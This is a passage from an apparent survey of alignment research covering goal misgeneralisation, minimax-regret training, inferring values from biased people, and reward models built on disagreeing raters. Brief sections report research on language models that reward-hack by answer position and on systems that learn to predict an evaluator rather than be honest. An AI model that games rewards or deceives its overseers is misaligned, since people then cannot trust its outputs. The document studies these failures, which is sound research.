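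In the full method, some features are easier to learn than others, and training on one can affect the value of another. The researchers estimated both effects from the agents' choices. The estimated learning strength was 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which fits the observation that red outweighed diamonds but not crosses. They fitted one set of 57 numbers for all 298 agents.

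The method predicted the favourite in 88% of pairs that had a clear one, or 79% not counting attempts that reached neither object. Its average prediction error, measured as a KL divergence, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. No method that adds up the values of features could have got below 0.125 on these data. The error rose only to 0.153 on agents that the researchers had left out of the fitting. When they fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the two-stage agents far better than chance.

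A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well on the full data, with an error of 0.153. A version that knew only the latest goal did much worse, at 0.204. So the goals an agent has trained on matter a great deal, but their order explains only a small part of the variation. The researchers trained each agent only once, so some differences between agents may be due to chance.

### Training on the levels where the goals come apart

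If a few unusual levels can teach the right goal, training could search for them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this by changing what the training tries to optimise. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over the training levels. Their alternative uses regret:

regret in a level = best reward any policy could get there − reward this policy gets there

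An adversary, a second part of the training system, picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret. The policy trains on those levels, and the adversary picks again. The method is called minimax regret because it aims to minimise the policy's maximum regret.

Suppose a mouse gets 1 point for reaching some cheese, which is in the top left corner in 990 of 1,000 training levels. The other ten are distinguishing levels, where going to the corner and going to the cheese earn different rewards. A policy that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points. A policy that always finds the cheese averages 1.00, only 0.01 more. If training stops anywhere within 0.02 points of the best average, it could produce either policy.

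A policy that seeks the cheese but gets lost 2% of the time in any level earns an average reward of 0.98. Ordinary training selects the policy that goes to the corner because it earns more during training. But if the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of levels once the system is in use, the corner policy's average falls to 0.10, while the cheese-seeking policy still averages 0.98.

Ranking the two policies by their largest regret reverses the order. The corner policy has no regret in 990 levels but a regret of 1 in the other ten, while the clumsy policy has a regret of 0.02 in every level. If an adversary finds those ten levels and uses them for half of the training, the corner policy's average reward falls to 0.5, which gives the mouse a strong incentive to look for the cheese.

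Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved general versions of both points. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If the proportion of distinguishing levels is at most ε, some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal perfectly. It loses at most 1 point in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most ε. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely training is to produce it.

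For minimax regret, they proved that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also gets within ε of the best possible average reward on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level. A single policy could then be optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, including levels that were extremely rare in training.

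The researchers also tried having the adversary pick the levels where the policy gets the least reward, but training failed. The adversary mostly chose mazes in which walls cut the cheese off, where no policy can earn reward or learn anything. Maximising regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in a maze that no policy can solve.

In practice, the adversary can't check every level, so the researchers used existing methods of unsupervised environment design. These methods generate a batch of levels, estimate the policy's regret in each, keep the levels with the highest estimates and train mainly on those. One method, ACCEL, also produces similar levels by making small changes to the ones it keeps.

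In two of three maze games, agents trained the ordinary way pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal with 1% of such levels, and some did so with fewer. The regret-based methods took up to twice as long to train.

The methods still performed worse than the theory predicted. When distinguishing levels were rare enough, most versions failed to find them and the policy again learned the wrong goal. When there were none, the only method that succeeded was a version of ACCEL that could move the cheese when it changed a level.

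Regret was also hard to estimate, because the best possible reward is usually unknown. The practical estimate uses the highest reward the policy has achieved so far in a level. In a game with keys and chests, the policy seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so this estimate missed much of the regret, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers supplied the exact best reward, agents trained with ACCEL learned the right goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished it from the wrong goal. Better regret estimates could therefore help a great deal, but researchers can calculate the exact best reward only in fairly simple games.

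The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. For example, an adversary that measured regret with the feeding robot's learned reward would find none in a policy that moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

### Asking which goal is meant

Another approach is to keep several goals that fit the training data and ask a person to choose between them. It builds on work in supervised learning such as *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which trains a set of models that all fit the labelled data but differ as much as possible on other data. Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun and called it concept extrapolation, which means extending a learned concept to situations where its old definition no longer determines what to do.

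Their agent first trained with the coin always on the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no reward. The algorithm compared images from these levels with the earlier ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. It could then show a person a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and ask which matched the intended goal. The agent then trained in the new levels with the chosen reward.

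This agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent and 65.4% for a version that asked nobody and maximised the average of the two candidates. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, although Armstrong and colleagues present it as a solution to the CoinRun problem. Unlike the standard agent, it also practised in the new kind of level, which may account for some of the gain. Armstrong and colleagues tested the algorithm, a company's proprietary product, in only one game.

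The idea is appealing because the question is so easy to answer. A person who saw one picture of the spoon at the patient's mouth and another of it behind the patient's head would choose correctly at once. Producing the right pair of pictures is difficult because the system needs examples of the new situation, and the intended goal has to be among its candidates.

A system with many candidate goals also has to decide when to ask people for guidance. Shah and colleagues warn that a system may be too cautious to be useful if it defers to people unless all its candidate goals favour the same action. If it instead weights the goals by plausibility, its behaviour may depend heavily on how plausible its designers initially rated each one.

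### Do mazes say anything about language models?

These results may well not carry over to chatbots. The maze agents started with random parameters and learned about crosses only by finding them. A language model is trained on text about coins, cheese and human intentions before reinforcement learning begins, and its users can tell it what they want. A preference for shape over colour in a small image-processing network also has no obvious equivalent in a chatbot.

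Brown and Young chose mazes so they could vary the training systematically. They trained 298 agents with 190 different training histories, which would be very expensive with large language models. They also argue that the basic question is the same for language models. Developers train these models in several stages, some of which are meant to shape the model's values, and nobody has a good theory of how the stages combine. They acknowledge that they tested only one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of task. Their results make it plausible that early goals persist in other systems, but the strengths they measured for particular features apply only to their mazes.

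Shah and colleagues found more direct evidence that language models can misgeneralise in a similar way. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of asking for the values of two unknowns before solving an expression. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", as if the task were to ask at least one question before answering. Gopher learned this behaviour from its prompt rather than from a reward, so the case is an example only under their broader definition.

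*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer parallel to CoinRun. The researchers trained language models on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was correct for every question, but the models learned to choose answers by position, and this carried over to kinds of question not in the training data. Further training without the bias reversed the change, though unevenly. A language model's prior knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn the intended goal.

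The argument behind these experiments also applies outside mazes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about using an evaluator's judgements to train an AI system to be honest. Even if every judgement during training is correct, the system may learn to predict what the evaluator would conclude instead of to be honest, because both goals lead to the same answers until the evaluator makes a mistake.

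The cause is harder to identify in a real product such as InstructGPT, which once gave detailed advice on shoplifting although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have trained mostly on innocent questions, for which informative answers were always good. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred harmful answers too, in which case the feedback was wrong.

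The experiments also provide little evidence of how common the problem is, since researchers designed most of them to produce it. Shah and colleagues propose measuring how common it is by changing, one at a time, features that stayed fixed during training, and counting how many changes lead a system to pursue the wrong goal.

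## Inferring values from people who act against their own interests

The maze agents trained on a correct reward, but nobody can write down a correct reward for what a person wants from life. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer one by looking for a reward that would explain the person's behaviour.

Economists have long inferred what people value from the choices they make, as Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Recommendations based on the inferred reward improved route quality by 16–24%.

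Any such inference needs an assumption about how values lead to actions. The simplest is that people always choose what is best for them. A more common one, called noisy or Boltzmann rationality, is that

probability of an action ∝ exp(α × expected value of the action)

If α is very large, the person always picks the best action, and if it is zero, they choose at random. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model, so RLHF makes the same assumption about its raters. The formula allows only for random mistakes, which become rarer the worse they are, so it does not fit someone who keeps making the same mistake.

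### A diner who means to eat well

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who lives in a small simulated town. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch is closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense even if she wanted a doughnut all along.

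Hyperbolic discounting can explain why a person might choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but change their preference when both payments are further away. A person who discounts hyperbolically multiplies the value of a reward by 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k sets how impatient they are. If k is 1 and the delay is measured in days, $100 now is worth $100 to them and $110 tomorrow is worth only $55, so they take the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth $3.23 and $3.44, so the person would rather wait for the $110.

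The same thing can happen on a walk. Suppose a meal at the café is worth 10 to Alice and a doughnut is worth 6. The nearer doughnut shop is 6 minutes away, the second is 7 minutes away, and the café is 1 minute beyond the second. With k = 1 and delays in minutes, her options are worth:

| Option | When she sets out | At the door of the second doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 6/7 = 0.86 | Not on her route |
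| Second doughnut shop | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/1 = 6 |
| Café | 10/9 = 1.11 | 10/2 = 5 |

Alice sincerely plans to go to the café and changes her mind at the door. This could not happen if she discounted exponentially. At a rate of 10% a minute, for example, the café would be worth 1.5 times as much as the second doughnut shop both when she made the plan and when she reached the door.

Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she does not foresee her change of mind. Beth has the same values and impatience, but she knows she would give in. She takes a detour that reaches the café in 10 minutes. When she sets out, the café is worth 10/11 = 0.91 to her, slightly more than the nearer doughnut shop.

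Suppose a learning system watches one person make three trips, two that end with doughnuts and one that takes the long route to the café. If the system assumes noisy rationality, it infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as a random error. Applied to the destinations alone, the Bradley-Terry formula would put doughnuts 0.69 points ahead. More data of the same kind would not help. If the person gave in nine times out of ten, the estimate would rise to 2.2 points and the system would become more confident in it. A chatbot that learns from its users' immediate approval runs a similar risk.

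Evans and colleagues instead consider many possible people, who differ in their values, beliefs, impatience, foresight and tendency to make random errors. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each, given the observed trips. After the three trips, their program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought so, but this is too close to an even split to show much.

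In another experiment, people explained a single trip without knowing about earlier ones. They mentioned temptation less often than a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer shop was open, or a preference for one branch. The program ranked the same three explanations highest. Anyone who wants to help Alice needs to know which explanation is right, because she might need information about the nearer shop or a route that avoids both shops. Since Alice is fictional, these experiments can show that the program reasons somewhat as people do, but not that it finds a real person's values.

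### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this ambiguity is much worse than it looks. They call whatever turns a person's values into actions the planner. It includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and bad habits. Behaviour reveals only what the planner and the reward produce together, and many pairs produce exactly the same actions:

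| How Alice plans | What she values | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| She gives in to nearby temptations | The café more than doughnuts | Keeping her away from the doughnut shop |
| She always does what is best for her | Exactly what she does | Letting her carry on |
| She always does what is worst for her | The opposite of what she does | Stopping her from doing what she chooses |
| She acts by reflex, whatever she values | Nothing | Nothing |

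Watching Alice in other towns would not rule out any of these pairs of planner and reward, because each can match what she would do in every possible situation. For any reward, there is some planner that would produce her behaviour from it.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. If a pair fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward reproduces that behaviour, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

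If the shortest program that reproduces everything Alice would do is a million bits long, the reflex explanation consists of that program plus a short instruction to ignore the reward, perhaps 100 bits. That makes it almost as short as any explanation can be. Temptation and a love of the café may well be the most compact way to predict what she does, but the reflex explanation can include the same program, with the output classed as a reflex.

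Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its negative. If we negate both Alice's true planner and her true reward, the two negations cancel, so the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by only a few bits. A system that accepted the negated pair would work towards whatever Alice most wants to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is probably longer than the reflex explanation, because it has to specify how far each action departs from the person's interests. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. The rest of the argument requires a programming language in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Taking the programs' running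 time into account does not avoid the problem.

The argument shows that a learner needs some assumption that no amount of behavioural data could provide. Learning values may still be possible, because the argument applies only to a learner that starts with no assumptions about how people's values affect their actions, and every practical method starts with some.

### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

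People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as reasonable behaviour. One assumption might be that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, which rules out the planner that always does the worst thing. Another might be that someone who regrets a choice has probably made a mistake.

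Researchers could design a system to assume that people have a particular bias, but they may pick the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a two-week paper a month early and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A system that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

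The researchers therefore tried to learn the biases and the values together. They simulated 12 kinds of people walking through grids with good and bad squares. Some gave in to temptation, some looked only a few steps ahead, some misjudged risks, and half also made random errors. The researchers assumed that each kind of person planned the same way in every grid, and trained a neural network to learn how. They then measured how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred values.

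| What the system assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| People choose perfectly | 67.0% |
| People choose well, apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Biases are unknown, but people's values are known in some grids | 89.5% |
| Biases are unknown, but people are close to rational | 86.4% |
| Biases are unknown, with neither of these extra assumptions | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. In the row above it, the network first learned to imitate a perfectly rational planner and then adjusted to the biased people. This starting point accounted for nearly all the difference in results.

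Learning the biases also had a drawback, because the network could plan only approximately. For a person who made no errors, an exact planning formula earned 98% of the maximum reward, while the network earned 87% even when some of the person's values were known. But the exact formula averaged only 72% across all 12 kinds of people, because it failed badly with some of those who made random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that a practical method would need better neural planners, and they did not test theirs on real people.

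A known bias can even make someone's values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a dangerous hole, with a different prize in each of two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so their choice doesn't show which prize they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize they value more.

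Other evidence may help when a person's actions do not show what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want the money and have worked out that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, though the two rewards are exact opposites. Seeing the steps of her reasoning would reveal which she wanted, provided that the observer could tell what each step was about, which is hard with a computer program and harder with a brain.

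A system can also change the situation and see how the person reacts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, while an AI system sees only the choices. If an option succeeds 50% of the time and the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes, it seems to the user to succeed 70% of the time. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option really succeeds 70% of the time. The paper proves that no amount of watching can distinguish these two users.

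Confirmation bias is different because it gets stronger as the user becomes more confident. If the system deliberately makes a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user overlooks the failures and carries on. With enough failures, the system can tell the two apart with any desired reliability, provided that the user was confident enough to begin with. This test reveals nothing about a user with a fixed bias who overlooks some successes but notices every failure. It also assumes that the user learns in a known way apart from the bias, so it only chooses between two specified planners and leaves the wider problem open. Running the test also requires the system to cause failures for the person it is supposed to help.

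Some errors fade with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still learning a task and choose better over time. It proves that some methods can infer such people's values reliably, and that in other cases no method can offer a guarantee. Alice's impatience may never fade, so these guarantees would not cover her.

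### How accurate the model of the person has to be

Even good assumptions about people will be slightly wrong. If small errors in them caused only small errors in the inferred values, research on human behaviour would steadily improve the results. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found reasons for both worry and hope.

In the worst case, a person can behave almost exactly as a learner predicts but have values very far from those it infers. One can construct such a hypothetical person for any set of recorded actions in a task with continuous actions, by adding a strange quirk that affects only those recorded actions. Real people are unlikely to have such a quirk.

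The hopeful result concerns people whose behaviour changes more regularly with their values. Roughly, if an option loses appeal as some value grows, it must not become attractive again as that value grows further. Under a precise version of this condition,

average squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × KL(real behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

where c measures how strongly behaviour depends on values. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves this limit.

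Hong and colleagues also tested this with recordings of ten people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. The players tended to crash because they did not allow enough for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then gradually changed the learner's assumptions about how people play from near-perfect play to this policy. The inferred values steadily improved, with no sign that a small error in the assumptions caused a large one in the result. But the learner had to infer only the position of the landing pad, which is much simpler than a person's values.

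Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the usual assumptions can tolerate. A learner that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. A learner that assumes noisy rationality still finds the right best policy if the person's most likely action is always the best one, however mistakes are distributed among the other actions. A wrong guess about the amount of random error does no harm. This may be why the method can work for experienced drivers, who probably choose a good route more often than any particular bad one. The result does not cover Alice, because her most likely action at the door of the doughnut shop is the mistake.

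The learner also has to know how much the person discounts the future. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate, or about what each action leads to, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one.

For example, suppose a person who is offered a loan counts next year's costs at 90% of their full size. Borrowing is worth 1,000 points to her now, and repaying will cost her 1,120 points next year. The loan is therefore worth 1,000 − 0.90 × 1,120 = −8, and she usually refuses it. A learner correctly infers the −8 from how often she refuses, but it assumes a rate of 91%, so it estimates that repaying would cost her about 1,108 points. Combining that estimate with her real rate of 90% gives the loan a value of about +3, which implies that she should accept it. An error of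 one percentage point reverses the answer because the two large amounts nearly cancel.

This also explains much of the apparent conflict with Hong and colleagues. Their experiments had a single unknown number, which left no room for large amounts that cancel, while Skalse and Abate allowed every possible reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner might avoid the problem by ruling out rewards with such amounts in advance, as long as it keeps the true one. They also object that Hong and colleagues compared rewards by their numerical distance, because two rewards can be very close by that measure and still rank every policy in opposite orders. For now, the reassuring results apply to simple tasks in which researchers already know roughly what people might want.

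Even a perfect model of someone's bias may not be enough to infer their values. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate describe a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the results 30, each one step after the last. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

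Another person might like being a member (+1), mildly dislike exercise (−1) and get no benefit from it. Joining is again worth 1 and exercising −1, so this person also joins and goes home. If both sometimes make random errors, they make them equally often. But without discounting, the first person would be 13 points better off for joining and exercising, while the second is right to go home. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity exists in nearly every such setting, even with unlimited data and a learner that knows exactly how the person discounts. To find out which of the two needs encouragement, someone would have to ask them or find evidence other than their gym visits.

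## Reward models trained on people who disagree

Researchers usually apply inverse reinforcement learning to work out what one person values. RLHF pools comparisons from hundreds or thousands of people and fits a single reward model to the combined data. Even if every rater reports their own preferences perfectly, that model can favour an answer that most of them would reject, and it can fail for groups from which the developers recruited few raters.

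### Two datasets that record who chose what

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then had about six conversations with language models: two on any topic they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model.

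For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built a larger dataset at Meta called Community Alignment. Raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India picked the best of four answers, judging by their own opinion alone.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 3,603 people living in five countries |
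| Date | Late 2023 | Spring and autumn 2025 |
| Source of the answers | 21 language models | One language model |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | One | At least ten for 2,582 of the prompts |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |

Neither dataset represents humanity. PRISM includes about 300 people each from the United States and the United Kingdom, in samples that roughly match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The other participants came from wherever Prolific had workers. All participants spoke English, and the sample as a whole leaned White, Western and educated.

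Zhang and colleagues wanted their raters to mirror the people who use generative AI in each country, but they missed this target by a wide margin. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, so even the Hindi speakers had to know some English. The researchers recruited a second wave of raters to reach groups they had missed, and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. That subset may still be unbalanced on other traits that affect people's values, such as religion or politics.

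### How far raters agree

PRISM has only one rater for each prompt, so it doesn't directly show how often raters agree, but its survey gives some indirect evidence. Most people agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether it should reflect their own values, where the average was 54 and the answers spread widely on both sides.

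Participants also preferred different answers when they asked the same thing, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked. No model came close to being everyone's favourite. In the US sample, the most popular of the 21 models was the top choice in only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four answers.

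Zhang and colleagues found a similar spread in a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and, for each one, chose between an ordinary answer from Llama and three others that the researchers had selected to express different values. Americans picked the ordinary answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Choices among the other three answers varied widely within every country, but the country averages hardly differed. A separate reward model for each country would therefore miss most of the disagreement on everyday questions like these.

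Some apparent disagreement is just inconsistency. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later and had them both rate and rank the same four conversations. People ranked their highest-rated conversation first only 68.8% of the time. The two methods put roughly 79% of all pairs in the same order. If people are this inconsistent within a few minutes, no reward model could predict their choices every time.

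Reward models also do worse where people disagree more. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that reward models' scores match human ratings of answers to open-ended questions less closely when the raters disagree about the answers.

### How a reward model counts votes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Its hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families, and they prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model doesn't receive the users' incomes, so it learns to give information about the grant a low score for every user.

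Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a single reward fitted to the preferences of people who disagree ranks answers by their average win rate, if raters compare every pair of answers equally often and there is plenty of data. An answer's average win rate is the share of people who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. This ranking method is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

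The result follows from how the Bradley-Terry model is fitted. Training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted average win rate equals its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must end up in the same order as the real win rates.

For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The win rates are:

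| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. A majority also prefers A to each of the other options, which makes A the Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to pick such winners among the known faults that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

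Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these numbers puts B about 0.31 points above A, which implies that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the mistake. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a policy that began by writing A and B equally often would end up writing B about 21 times as often as A.

A committee might well choose B as a compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. But the result depends on C, an answer that nobody ranks first. If the developers drop C from the data, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins with 60%. A also wins if they keep C but show the pairs A–C and B–C each less than half as often as A–B. In practice, the mix of answers depends on what the base model happens to write, so the developers may determine which answer wins without realising it.

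The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If everyone who prefers A claims to like B least, B's average win rate falls from 70% to 40%, and A wins. Slightly more than a third of them lying would be enough. This matters little when raters are paid strangers with no stake in the result, but it could matter for a chatbot that learns from its users' votes on political questions.

Because comparisons don't record how much people care, they can also hide a large benefit to a minority. Suppose that 80% of students in the college example lose 1 point of benefit by having to read about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Including the information is worth 3.2 points per student on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. The ranking is correct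 if hidden differences between people add the same kind of random variation to every answer, but the college example doesn't meet that condition because the grant matters far more to one group than to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn against giving more weight to strong preferences, since this could give control to the people with the most extreme views.

### What reward models learn from PRISM and Community Alignment

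A reward model could cope with some disagreement by learning general reasons why people prefer one answer to another. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested how far this happens. For each pair of answers in the two datasets, they calculated

memorisation = accuracy when the pair was in the training data − accuracy when it was held out

Accuracy here means the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's actual choice, averaged over several training runs. If the model gives that choice 90% after training on the pair and 50% otherwise, the memorisation score is the difference, 0.4. A score near zero means that training on the pair made little or no difference, either because a general rule already covered it or because the model could not learn it.

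To get both numbers, the researchers trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of each dataset. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was held out of the other five. They kept all of a person's comparisons together, so the model could not predict a held-out choice from that person's other choices. They then labelled the answers for 84 features, such as politeness, emotion and flattery, and looked for features that predicted accuracy and memorisation.

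In PRISM, one of the strongest influences was which language model had written the answers. The reward model never received the language models' names, but it could apparently recognise their styles. It gave higher scores to answers from the language models that people tended to like, and it did much worse on held-out pairs in which someone had preferred an answer from an unpopular one. When such pairs were in the training data, the reward model learned many of them as exceptions. Favouring certain language models from 2023 can help on a test drawn from PRISM, but it is of little use for judging a new model's answers.

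That shortcut was not available in Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the answers. The researchers used about 770 people from its balanced, English-language part. The reward model was much less accurate on held-out choices by people who had at most finished secondary school. Unlike the rest, nearly all of these people had joined in the second wave of recruitment, which Zhang and colleagues had run partly to reach less educated people. They didn't differ from the rest in their command of English or in the topics they discussed.

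Verhoeven and colleagues think the reward model had memorised the recruitment wave, which they regard as an accident of how the dataset was built. They may be right, but recruitment wave and level of education overlap so much that the data can't easily separate their effects. Perhaps less educated people do want different answers. In either case, a reward model trained mostly on data from other people predicted their choices badly.

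The study also found that reward models memorised the wrong cases, becoming very confident about pairs in which the rater had strongly preferred one answer, instead of using their capacity for close and difficult ones. In PRISM, the models tended to have middling accuracy on pairs with opinionated answers to political questions, whether or not they had trained on those pairs. We would expect this if people with opposite views made opposite choices and the model had to give each answer a single score for all of them. These findings are associations, and the estimates are noisy because they rest on five held-out runs per pair. A smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

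### Whose opinions get the highest scores

A reward model keeps some of its base model's values, so the people who supplied the training data are not the only source of skew. This makes it useful to test finished reward models directly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven publicly available reward models 493 questions from American opinion surveys and had them score every possible reply. Elle then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the real replies of 60 groups of people.

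How closely a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model, but the models ranked similarly in which groups they matched best and worst, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. All seven tended to match people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people at the political extremes worst. Instructing a reward model to represent a particular group barely changed its scores, and most models matched the groups better without such instructions. The models also differed in how they scored stereotypes. UltraRM consistently scored stereotyped sentences above sentences that contradicted the stereotype.

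Less educated people came out well here and badly in the study by Verhoeven and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Elle compared opinions on survey questions, while Verhoeven and colleagues predicted choices between chatbot answers. Elle's measure can also mislead, because a reward model that barely distinguishes between the replies produces nearly equal percentages. These will match whichever group is most evenly divided, even if the model has learned nothing about that group. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may have a different skew.

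A more recent test is easier in one respect, because the user says what they want. For each of 1,097 tasks, Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, had language models write four answers in different styles, then four versions of the request, each suited to one of the answers. For example, one request asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop. A good reward model should rank a different answer highest when the request changes.

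The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer out of four only 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With two answers to choose from, the best score was 69.97%. Each request described what was wanted, so missing context doesn't explain these errors. The reward models seem to have learned a general idea of a good answer that they apply too rigidly. However, language models wrote the test's requests and answers and did most of the quality checks, while people inspected a random 20%. Some of the supposedly wrong choices may be acceptable to a real user.

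### Recruiting more people and offering them more varied answers

The obvious remedy is to ask a wider range of people. Kirk and colleagues tested this with the PRISM data by letting different groups of Americans choose one model for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that left people worse off on average, and groups of 100 men generally made worse choices for the whole population than mixed groups of 100.

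But average satisfaction can rise while a minority is left worse off. When 100 white people chose, average satisfaction in the whole US sample was slightly higher than when a representative group of 100 did, but people who were not white were worse off. Recruiting more widely adds more people's votes to the data, but the fitted reward still combines them by the Borda count. In the college example, even a perfectly representative sample of students would vote against mentioning the grant.

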